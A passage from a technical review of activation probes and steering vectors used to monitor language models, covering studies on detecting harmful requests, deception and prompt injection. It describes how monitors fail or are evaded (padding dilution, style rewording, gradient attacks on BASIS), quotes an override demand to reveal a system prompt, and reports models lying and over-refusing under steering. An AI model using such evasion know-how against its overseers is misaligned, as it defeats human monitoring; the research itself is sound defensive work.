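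With attention weighting, this problem still occurs, but only in longer documents. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request gets about 75% of the total weight in the 1,000-token document, which is enough to detect it. In a document of 900,000 tokens it gets about 0.3%, and the overall score is again close to −1.

The maximum is 10 in every case, so padding can't hide the request. But each extra harmless token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores too high, the probe wrongly flags about 0.1% of 100-token prompts and nearly all 900,000-token prompts. A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence.

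No method of pooling across tokens is best for every property. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared three such methods on sentences about environmental, social and governance topics. Using only the last token worked best on the environmental task, while taking the maximum across tokens worked best on the social and governance tasks.

### High-stakes conversations

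The most encouraging evidence on new inputs comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). They tried to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. All their training data was synthetic. GPT-4o first generated situations, then wrote messages for each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. Simply asking GPT-4o for examples had produced text that relied on a few telltale words, so they also filtered out text dominated by such words.

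They tested the probes on six other datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical transcripts, posts about mental health and records of tool use. Only the tool-use data was synthetic. Their best probes, which used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, had a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probes that averaged across tokens or weighted them by attention did well, while those that used only the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

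The probes also needed only about a millionth of the computation. An attention probe uses roughly 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a monitor based on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair if the system already uses Llama-3.3-70B to answer its users.

The AUROC somewhat overstates how well the probes would work in practice, though. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded conversations it rated as ambiguous, which are common in real traffic. Even on the clear cases, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. If 1% of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 4,300 of the 10,000 and raise 9,900 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore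 recommend probes as a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute.

Hand-written prompts revealed some crude mistakes. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". It could also miss prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering". Putting a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before one for instructions on harassing people in the street also lowered the score, as one would expect if harmless text dilutes the signal.

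Adding just 32 real labelled examples from the intended setting noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data was still useful when 256 real examples were available.

### Long prompts and disguised attacks

Kramár and colleagues had a harder task, because requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work. They listed 3,175 training prompts, of which only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They left out long prompts because training on them took a lot of computation. They then tested the probes on several changes at once, including very long prompts made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

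They designed new probes for these conditions. Each one passes every activation through a small neural network first, so it is no longer strictly linear. MultiMax has several scoring vectors, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds the results:

$$f(S) = \sum_h \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of the small network for token $j$, and $v_h$ is one of the scoring vectors. Another design computes attention-weighted averages within sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Kramár and colleagues chose this rolling-window probe for their further experiments. A third design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

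The table gives error rates in percent. The first two columns of figures show false alarms on ordinary requests, and the others show missed attacks. "Rewritten" attacks are short ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story.

| Detector | Short, harmless | Long, harmless | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
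| Linear probe, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
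| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The mean probe caught most short attacks and almost none of the long ones. The attention probe did little better on long attacks, missing 88% of them, but it raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts. These results fit dilution better than the tendency to raise false alarms that Kramár and colleagues describe.

A probe trained with attention weighting and switched to the maximum only for testing caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling-window probe avoided both extremes. Training the attention probe on long prompts also did, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

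The new designs solved the problem of input length but little else. The rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than 40% of rewritten attacks. On public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any of the new designs, so the new designs help mainly when the inputs change in a known way. Differences between the best designs were not statistically significant.

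Sending uncertain cases to a prompted language model helps with some of the remaining errors. The operator sets two thresholds on the probe's score, accepts prompts below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. One combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the errors, so the probe must have been right in some cases where Flash was wrong. McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that a probe improved when they combined it with a worse language model. But the language model never checks prompts that the probe scores as clearly harmless, and these may include diluted attacks.

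The table's error rates are for research probes that informed the ones Google deployed, not for the live system. Kramár and colleagues also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Deception probes and writing style

Deception probes are meant to detect when a model's output differs from what it internally represents as true. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one version on examples that instructed the model to be either honest or deceptive. Reported AUROCs for such probes are often above 0.96 on clean tests.

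*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) built similar probes for four sizes of Gemma 3. Each model answered factual questions under instructions to tell the truth or to lie, and a logistic-regression probe read the activation at the last token of the answer. The AUROC was at least 0.998 for every size. When Kumar changed only the style, using eight variants such as pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

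More varied training data restored almost all of the lost performance. Kumar added training examples in four of the styles and tested the new probes on the other four. Their average AUROC was 0.979 on the smaller model and 0.983 on the larger one. The activations had therefore contained a usable signal, but the original probe had learned a direction that worked only for neutral prose.

There are two reasons for caution about the recovery. First, the instructions to lie did not always work, and between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been real lies. A probe could score very well by detecting the instruction, which would be absent when a model deceives on its own initiative. Second, the new styles still involved the same kind of deception. When Kumar moved probes between kinds of deception, for example from false answers to role-play, they often failed, and refitting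 them at the layer best suited to the new kind did not help.

Other work on deception has found the same problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70% of a deception probe's performance to the instructions used to create its training data. Probes for a particular type of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved accuracy by 20% on average. A much larger detector does not remove the problem either. Anthropic fine-tuned whole language models to detect their own lies, and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

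### From synthetic data to real customers

Privacy can make it impossible to collect real training examples. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes one such case. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained detectors for this information on synthetic English and Japanese messages, without access to the real ones, then tested them on real customer traffic.

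The detectors read the activations of a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message alongside the model that answers the customer. They classify every token rather than an average over the message, which would dilute the signal from a short phone number. They process the text in overlapping pieces of at most 128 tokens. Goodfire explains that activations tend to grow larger as a text gets longer, which is another reason probes trained on short texts can fail on long ones.

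Goodfire compared probes on the raw activations with probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder. Both kinds used ensembles of decision trees instead of a linear formula. The sparse-autoencoder probes lost much less accuracy on the real messages. Earlier studies mostly found no such advantage. Goodfire lists several possible reasons for the difference, including the Japanese text and a larger gap between training and test data, but doesn't settle on one.

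Rakuten deployed the sparse-autoencoder probes. They had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to do the task, and they cost 10 to 500 times less than larger language models of similar accuracy. However, reading activations was convenient but not necessary for this task, because a smaller text classifier fine-tuned on the same synthetic data found the exact boundaries of personal details equally well and did better when partial matches counted.

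Because the probe reads only the separate Llama model's activations, Rakuten can replace the model that answers customers without refitting the probe. However, Rakuten has to pay to run a second model, and the probe can only detect properties of the text. It couldn't reveal whether the model that answers customers was being deceptive.

### Why some probes cope with new inputs

The obvious explanation is that some probes had more varied training data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) shows that how much variety a probe needs depends on what it is meant to detect. The main experiments used Gemma-3-27B and three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each property had four to six test sets, one for each kind of conversation. The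 four for high-stakes situations came from McKenzie and colleagues.

When the training and test examples were of the same kind, the three properties were about equally easy to learn. A probe typically needed only 7 to 11 synthetic examples to reach half of its eventual improvement. But when Checkervarty trained a probe on real examples of one kind and tested it on the others, the median AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for instruction following. Refusing a harmless request and contradicting a supplied document are both failures to follow instructions, but training a probe on one kind of failure generally did little to help it detect the others.

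This helps explain why McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe trained on high-stakes examples from one kind of text mostly works on other kinds, even though texts such as medical notes and chatbot conversations look very different. A probe for a different property won't necessarily transfer as well just because the method is identical.

Checkervarty also gives a rough rule for how much more data a mixed training set needs than a set made only of the right kind. If there are $K$ kinds of conversation and the AUROC between kinds is $T$, the multiple is

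$$R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

For instruction following, with six kinds and an AUROC of 0.59, the rule gives 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. For high-stakes situations, with four kinds and an AUROC of 0.87, it gives 1.8, and the measured value was 1.5. On real examples, the estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 test sets. An operator can measure $T$ on synthetic data before seeing any real traffic, but must first list the relevant kinds of conversation.

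More examples are a poor substitute for relevant ones. Instruction-following probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 with 590 examples from a general prompt. The same number of examples gave 0.84 when Checkervarty described the relevant kinds of conversation in the prompt.

The other results largely fit this account. Kumar's probes worked on four new writing styles after training on four others, but training on one type of deception did not make them work on another. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that probes trained on English versions of AgentDojo tasks worked well on Chinese versions, and vice versa. The translation preserved the structure of the tasks, so little changed except the language.

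A probe's reliability on new data also depends on whether the property it detects is visible in the text. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, found that probes for visible behaviours held up well on new data, while those for behaviours that depend on the model's intentions, such as deception or deliberately poor performance, were fragile. A phone number is recognisable in any message, but the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a play.

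Superficial similarity between datasets, however, is a weak guide to how well a probe will transfer. Bakker and Louizos fitted a standard probe on MATH, a collection of maths problems, and tested it with the same model on GSM8K, another such collection. The AUROC was only 0.63. For transfer between two datasets of harmful and harmless conversations, it averaged 0.78.

Nobody can list every kind of failure in advance. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, on seven types of failure kept out of their training data, including lying about tool errors and extreme flattery. At a low false positive rate, the guard models caught an average of 39% of these failures. Adding detectors that flag any conversation unlike the training data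 raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than came from using a guard model 20 times larger. However, these detectors can flag harmless conversations merely because they are unusual.

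## What a high detection score does and does not show

Published detectors often reach an AUROC above 0.95, but a score this high does not show that a detector is detecting harmfulness in the model's activations, or that it will catch the attacks that do damage. The harmful and harmless examples may differ in some other way, and the detector may be responding to that difference. Even a detector that does respond to attacks may do worst on the ones that succeed.

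Machine-learning researchers call the first problem shortcut learning. A classifier uses whatever most easily distinguishes the two groups it was fitted to. If all the harmful examples come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, the two sets of examples probably also differ in length and phrasing, and the classifier may use those differences instead of harmfulness. Testing it on more examples from the same two collections will not reveal the mistake.

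### Probes compared with word counts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes that detect harmful requests rely on shortcuts. They used models from three families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted each probe to one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two datasets.

They then gave the same task to naive Bayes, an old statistical method that counts how often words and short runs of words appear in each group and uses no language model. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. A classifier can therefore pass this test without understanding harm, though the similar scores don't prove that the probes rely on the same words.

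The probes did very badly on new datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless data, and with either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful data. The probes caught 0% to 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another new dataset, but only 1% of AdvBench and none of HarmBench. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the requests in AdvBench are worded as instructions, like the harmless prompts in Alpaca.

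To test directly whether the probes detect harm, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammatical structure and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harmfulness should not flag these prompts, but across three models and four datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them.

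GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the originals. After this change, a Gemma-3-4B probe trained on AdvBench correctly accepted 83% of the prompts, up from 24%, and a Qwen2.5-14B probe trained on HarmBench correctly accepted 100%, up from 37%. Individual words also affected the probes. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the prompts.

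These experiments are strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and trigger words, but two features of the design probably exaggerate the problem. Each probe was trained on only one harmful dataset, much less variety than a careful builder would use. The cleaning instructions also asked for replacements that resembled the original words, so "launder money" could become "launder clothes". Some cleaned prompts were therefore odd as well as harmless, and the rewording may have helped partly by making them sound normal.

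When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models themselves to classify the original prompts as harmful or harmless, the models were right at least 96% of the time on every dataset. This suggests that the probes failed to use information the models had. However, the reported comparison covers only the original prompts, so it doesn't show how well the models would have classified the cleaned ones.

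### Leaving out a whole dataset

In a stricter test, called leave-one-dataset-out, the researcher fits a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. Ordinary cross-validation also tests on unseen prompts, but the probe has trained on other prompts from the same datasets. For this test, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and ordinary text such as office emails.

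AUROC of linear probes under the two kinds of test:

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The figures in the last column pool scores from many separately fitted probes, whose scales may not match. That alone could lower the AUROC a little, but accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On Mosscap, a set of attempts to trick a model into revealing a password, the Llama probe was right 99.5% of the time when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% of the time when it had not.

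The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent without training on any of them, but only 42.8% of the requests in HarmBench. On Qwen-3.5-2B, the same procedure caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A high average therefore does not reliably predict how a probe will do on a particular new source of text.

Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. A classifier that Fomin trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 89.1% of the time using the last layer's activations, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. The problem also affects five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts more evenly, where leaving the whole dataset out of training lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 points.

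Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some training examples more weight, and none raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points. One remedy, removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent, and the overall result was slightly worse. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks, so deleting them can also weaken detection.

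It is less clear which shortcuts cause the drop. Fomin found that a second probe, built on the sparse autoencoder, seemed to use 14 features only because certain datasets were in its training data. Removing these features changed the AUROC by just 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts explain the drop.

### The banner control

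A more targeted control changes only the content of an attack, not its appearance. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes such a control for agents that read screenshots, and Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, give detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing sessions through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, adding a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each session. A linear probe distinguished the attacked screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

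They then replaced the banner's content in three ways, keeping its position, size and colours the same. One version had scrambled letters, another had a harmless instruction, and the third was a coloured rectangle with no text. The probe scored all three without any retraining.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
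| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated scrambled, meaningless banners from clean screenshots as well as it did malicious ones. When Li and colleagues tested whether it could tell malicious banners from scrambled ones, its AUROC was no better than chance. The original AUROC of 0.998 therefore seems to come mostly from the presence of a banner with text. A probe like this could raise false alarms on cookie notices and advertisements.

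The probe may still have picked up something about meaning. It scored the malicious banner higher than the harmless instruction in 90% of the test sessions, but there were only 20 sessions, and the harmless instructions came from a pool of five. The 95% interval for the comparison with scrambled letters, 0.33 to 0.65, is also wide enough to include a moderate effect. For these reasons, neither paper concludes that the probe ignores content.

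Li and colleagues also tested attacks that add text to a web page's underlying structure or to a tool's output. The probe distinguished these attacks from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.705 for web pages and 0.771 for tool outputs. A simple classifier given only four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored a perfect 1.000. That score was guaranteed because every attack added text and every clean prompt had an increase of zero. It is evidence of a flaw in the test data, but not of what the probe was using.

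A more informative test compares the attacks with harmless added text of roughly the same length. The probe tended to score the harmless additions higher than the attacks, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362. The lengths did not match exactly, so this doesn't prove that the scores were unrelated to content, but a probe that detected malicious instructions would be unlikely to produce this result.

### Present, recognised or obeyed

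A detector could pass all of these tests and still miss the attacks that matter most, because an attack involves three separate events. An injection is present if the text contains an instruction planted by an attacker. The model recognises the injection if its activations or written reasoning mark that instruction as suspicious, and obeys the injection if it carries out the instruction. Presence depends only on the text, while recognition and obedience also depend on the model.

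Gupta and Tembey sorted their 2,000 attacks on each model by outcome, using GPT-5.6 to judge whether the response had followed the injected instruction. Qwen followed it in 800 attacks and Gemma in 569. In one successful attack, Qwen was told to translate a text and keep a key secret. The text contained a request for the key, and Qwen revealed it. In a failed attack, meeting notes included a blunt demand to ignore all rules and reveal the system prompt. Qwen refused and offered to summarise the meeting.

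Gupta and Tembey compared five signals from inside the models:

- PIShield is a probe at the last token of the prompt, trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones.
- J-lens, a tool from Anthropic, translates activations into words the model might be about to use. Gupta and Tembey added a probe that looks for words related to attacks.
- Attention Tracker measures how far attention shifts from the user's instruction to the outside text.
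- The role-confusion score measures whether the model represents the outside text as if it came from the system prompt, which has more authority.
- The exposure probe reads the model's state just before it responds. Its training labels record whether the latest tool output contained an injection.

The table gives the AUROC for attacks that the model followed and for attacks that it resisted, each compared with the same harmless prompts.

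| Signal | Qwen, followed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, followed | Gemma, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost identical overall AUROCs, 0.793 and 0.794, but PIShield does much better on attacks that would have failed anyway, and Attention Tracker does much better on attacks that work.

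Gupta and Tembey attribute the difference to what each method measures. A model has to use information from the outside text to obey an injected instruction, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that. PIShield responds to signs that an injection is present. These signs are strongest in blatant attacks, which are also easier for the model to reject. A subtle attack may look less like an injection and influence the response more.

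This explanation fits most of the results, but not those of the exposure probe. Its training labels also recorded only whether an injection was present, yet it did better on successful attacks. So the training target alone doesn't determine which attacks a detector catches best.

The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey added a passage to some failed attacks, telling the model to treat the injected instruction as the controlling request. These rewritten attacks make up 41% of the successes on Gemma, so a detector's score there may partly reflect its response to that passage. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the pattern is similar, so the rewriting probably does not fully explain the pattern.

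Some detectors catch weak and dangerous attacks at similar rates. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports on two production detectors of prompt injections. The attacks they missed succeeded against a live model 39% to 44% of the time, and the attacks they caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time.

Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues), which introduced the exposure probe, examined Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in 634 turns in which the probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of these turns, the model noted the risk but failed to act on it. In another 31%, its reasoning never mentioned the risk.

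The gap persisted when Dong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite injections until they worked. Without retraining, the probe detected these successful attacks on Qwen3-8B with an AUROC of 0.999. The model obeyed the injections even though they were clearly detectable in its activations, which Dong and colleagues call a knowledge–action gap.

### Predicting which attacks will succeed

A builder can fit separate detectors for whether a prompt contains an injection and whether the model obeys it. BASIS, the system by Qin and colleagues, does this with two sparse linear probes that use the same attention ratios. They trained the first on clean and attacked prompts, and the second only on attacked prompts, labeled by whether the model obeyed.

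The first probe detects injections almost perfectly, but when Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with an average of 0.953 for the second probe. The two probes also used largely different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, detecting an injection typically took about 10 heads, while predicting success took 100 to 300.

BASIS rejects a prompt only if the first probe detects an injection and the second predicts that the model will follow it. The second condition matters when the attacked text also contains something the user needs. For example, an application that classifies product reviews may receive a review with an injected instruction at the end. If the model would not follow the instruction, blocking the review only prevents the application from classifying it.

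Qin and colleagues tested this kind of task on Qwen3-8B with 500 attacks. With a basic prompt, the model resisted 322 of them. A defence based only on whether an attack was present would have blocked all 322. BASIS blocked 12.4% of them, but it also let through 8 attacks that succeeded (1.6% of the 500). With the two most carefully worded prompts, the model resisted every attack, and BASIS blocked almost none. BASIS did worse on average across all models and tasks, blocking 18.4% of the attacks that the models would have resisted and catching 93.2% of those that they would have obeyed.

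An attacker who can see the probe's scores can evade detection more often. Qin and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find text that made the model obey while keeping the second probe's score low. The share of successful attacks that BASIS caught fell from 94% to 73%, and 24% of all attacks got through. The test used only 50 attacks, so these figures are uncertain.

The second probe also depends more on the particular model. To label its training data, the builder must run the model on each attack and record whether it obeys. If an update makes the model more resistant, some of those labels become wrong, even if the model's activations hardly change. Labels that record only whether the text contains an injection remain correct.

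### Why a presence detector can still be useful

Defenders of probes can reply that an operator often doesn't need to know whether an attack would succeed. If a bank's agent has no legitimate reason to accept instructions from a transaction record, the operator can block any record that contains them. Some work will be lost, but that may be acceptable when a successful attack could transfer money.

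The operator can also use the detector to trigger a milder response than blocking. Dong and colleagues ran the exposure probe on each turn. Whenever its score exceeded 0.5, they began the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions, and did the same for the next three turns. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

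Most of the protection came from the inserted reasoning, not from the probe. Inserting it at every turn reduced attack success by about as much, to 3.6% and zero. But it also lowered the share of clean tasks that Qwen3.5-27B completed from 92.4% to 82.4%. When the probe triggered the insertion, the model completed 89.7%. A detector can therefore limit a defence's side effects even if it can't predict whether an attack will succeed.

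Imperfect probes can also be better than the alternatives. Even under leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin's Llama probe caught 53% of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 3.7%. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that reads only text, caught 27% with a false positive rate of 3.0%. LlamaGuard did better on plainly harmful requests, which its training specifically covers, catching 97% of them compared with the probe's 65%.

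More varied training data removes some shortcuts. Two studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Fomin, tested last-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues trained their probes with one harmful dataset, and the probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench and 8% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on which dataset was used for training. Fomin trained on every dataset except the one being tested, and those probes caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. The studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that variety helped a great deal with AdvBench and much less with HarmBench.

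Dong and colleagues offer the strongest evidence for this reply. They trained their probes on eight combinations of task area, attack wording and system prompt, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between training and test performance narrowed as they added training examples, as one would expect if larger training sets made the probe rely less on shortcuts. The Qwen3-8B probe also reached an AUROC of 0.965 on data from two other benchmarks.

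These figures are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues used the test results to choose the layer for each model. Their method also scored lower in Gupta and Tembey's comparison, with overall AUROCs of 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma, although that comparison used different models and a different prompt format.

To find out what their probes respond to, Dong and colleagues also asked each model about 128 possible descriptions of its situation and checked which answers best matched the probe's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the description that a tool output contains "a directive about how I should respond", ahead of the description that a prompt injection is present. Harmless tool outputs can also contain such directives, such as an instruction in an error message to retry with a different date format.

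## Steering: changing behaviour by adding a direction

Steering changes the model's answer directly instead of flagging a problem. A steering vector is as easy to build as a simple probe, but its effect on a given prompt is much harder to predict.

### Building and adding a steering vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steers Llama-2-7B-chat towards various traits, including a preference for small immediate rewards. A typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun makes two copies of the question, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer, then runs both through the model and records the layer 13 activation at the final letter of each.

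Subtracting the patient activation from the impatient one gives a difference $\Delta_i$. The steering vector is the average of these differences over 250 questions:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i$$

This is the same difference of means that some probes use. Each time the model produces a token, the operator adds the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda s$$

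If $h = (3, 4)$ and $s = (0, 2)$, a strength $\lambda$ of 1 changes the activation to (3, 6). A strength of −1 changes it to (3, 2), which should make the model more patient.

Finding a good layer and strength takes trial and error. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer on validation data and chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-chat. A low strength may have no effect, and a very high one degrades the text.

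### Steering only when a detector fires

A vector added to every prompt also affects the harmless ones. Conditional activation steering, the subject of *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), avoids this by using two vectors. A condition vector $c$ acts as the detector, and the operator adds the behaviour vector $v$ only if the activation is similar enough to $c$:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

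Suppose $c = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 2)$, $\alpha = 1$ and the threshold $\theta = 0.7$. A harmful prompt with activation (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8 with $c$, so the rule changes its activation to (4, 5). A harmless prompt with activation (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6, so the rule leaves it unchanged. But a maths problem with activation (8, 6) also has a similarity of 0.8, so the model may refuse to solve it.

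Real systems usually check the condition at an earlier layer than the one they steer. On some models the rule is triggered when the similarity is below the threshold, so the builder has to choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. *Programming Refusal* describes the results as highly sensitive to these settings. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the standard implementation checks only while the model is processing the prompt, so it can't react to anything that first appears in the answer.

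The detector is often the weak point. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) followed the original procedure on three small models, and the best detectors it found had F1 scores of only 70% to 73%. They often failed to trigger steering, which limited how much it reduced toxic text. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports the opposite error. Models with conditional steering scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector classified most of the problems as harmful, and the model refused to answer them.

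### The refusal direction

The refusal direction, which the detector by Yin and colleagues also uses, comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They calculated the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction. They then used validation prompts to pick the vector that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour.

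In tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse ordinary requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma-7B replied that this information could be dangerous. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) proposes a way to limit this effect.

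*Minionese* (2026) describes later findings that complicate the idea of a single direction. Many different directions can control refusal, and the direction for recognising harm is separate from the one for refusing. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, use the refusal direction for protection. They build it into the model permanently by changing every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

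$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat{s}\, \bar{w}^{\top}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $u$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar{w} \cdot u)$ times the refusal direction to the output, so the size of the change depends on the input. Finding the direction took only 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions.

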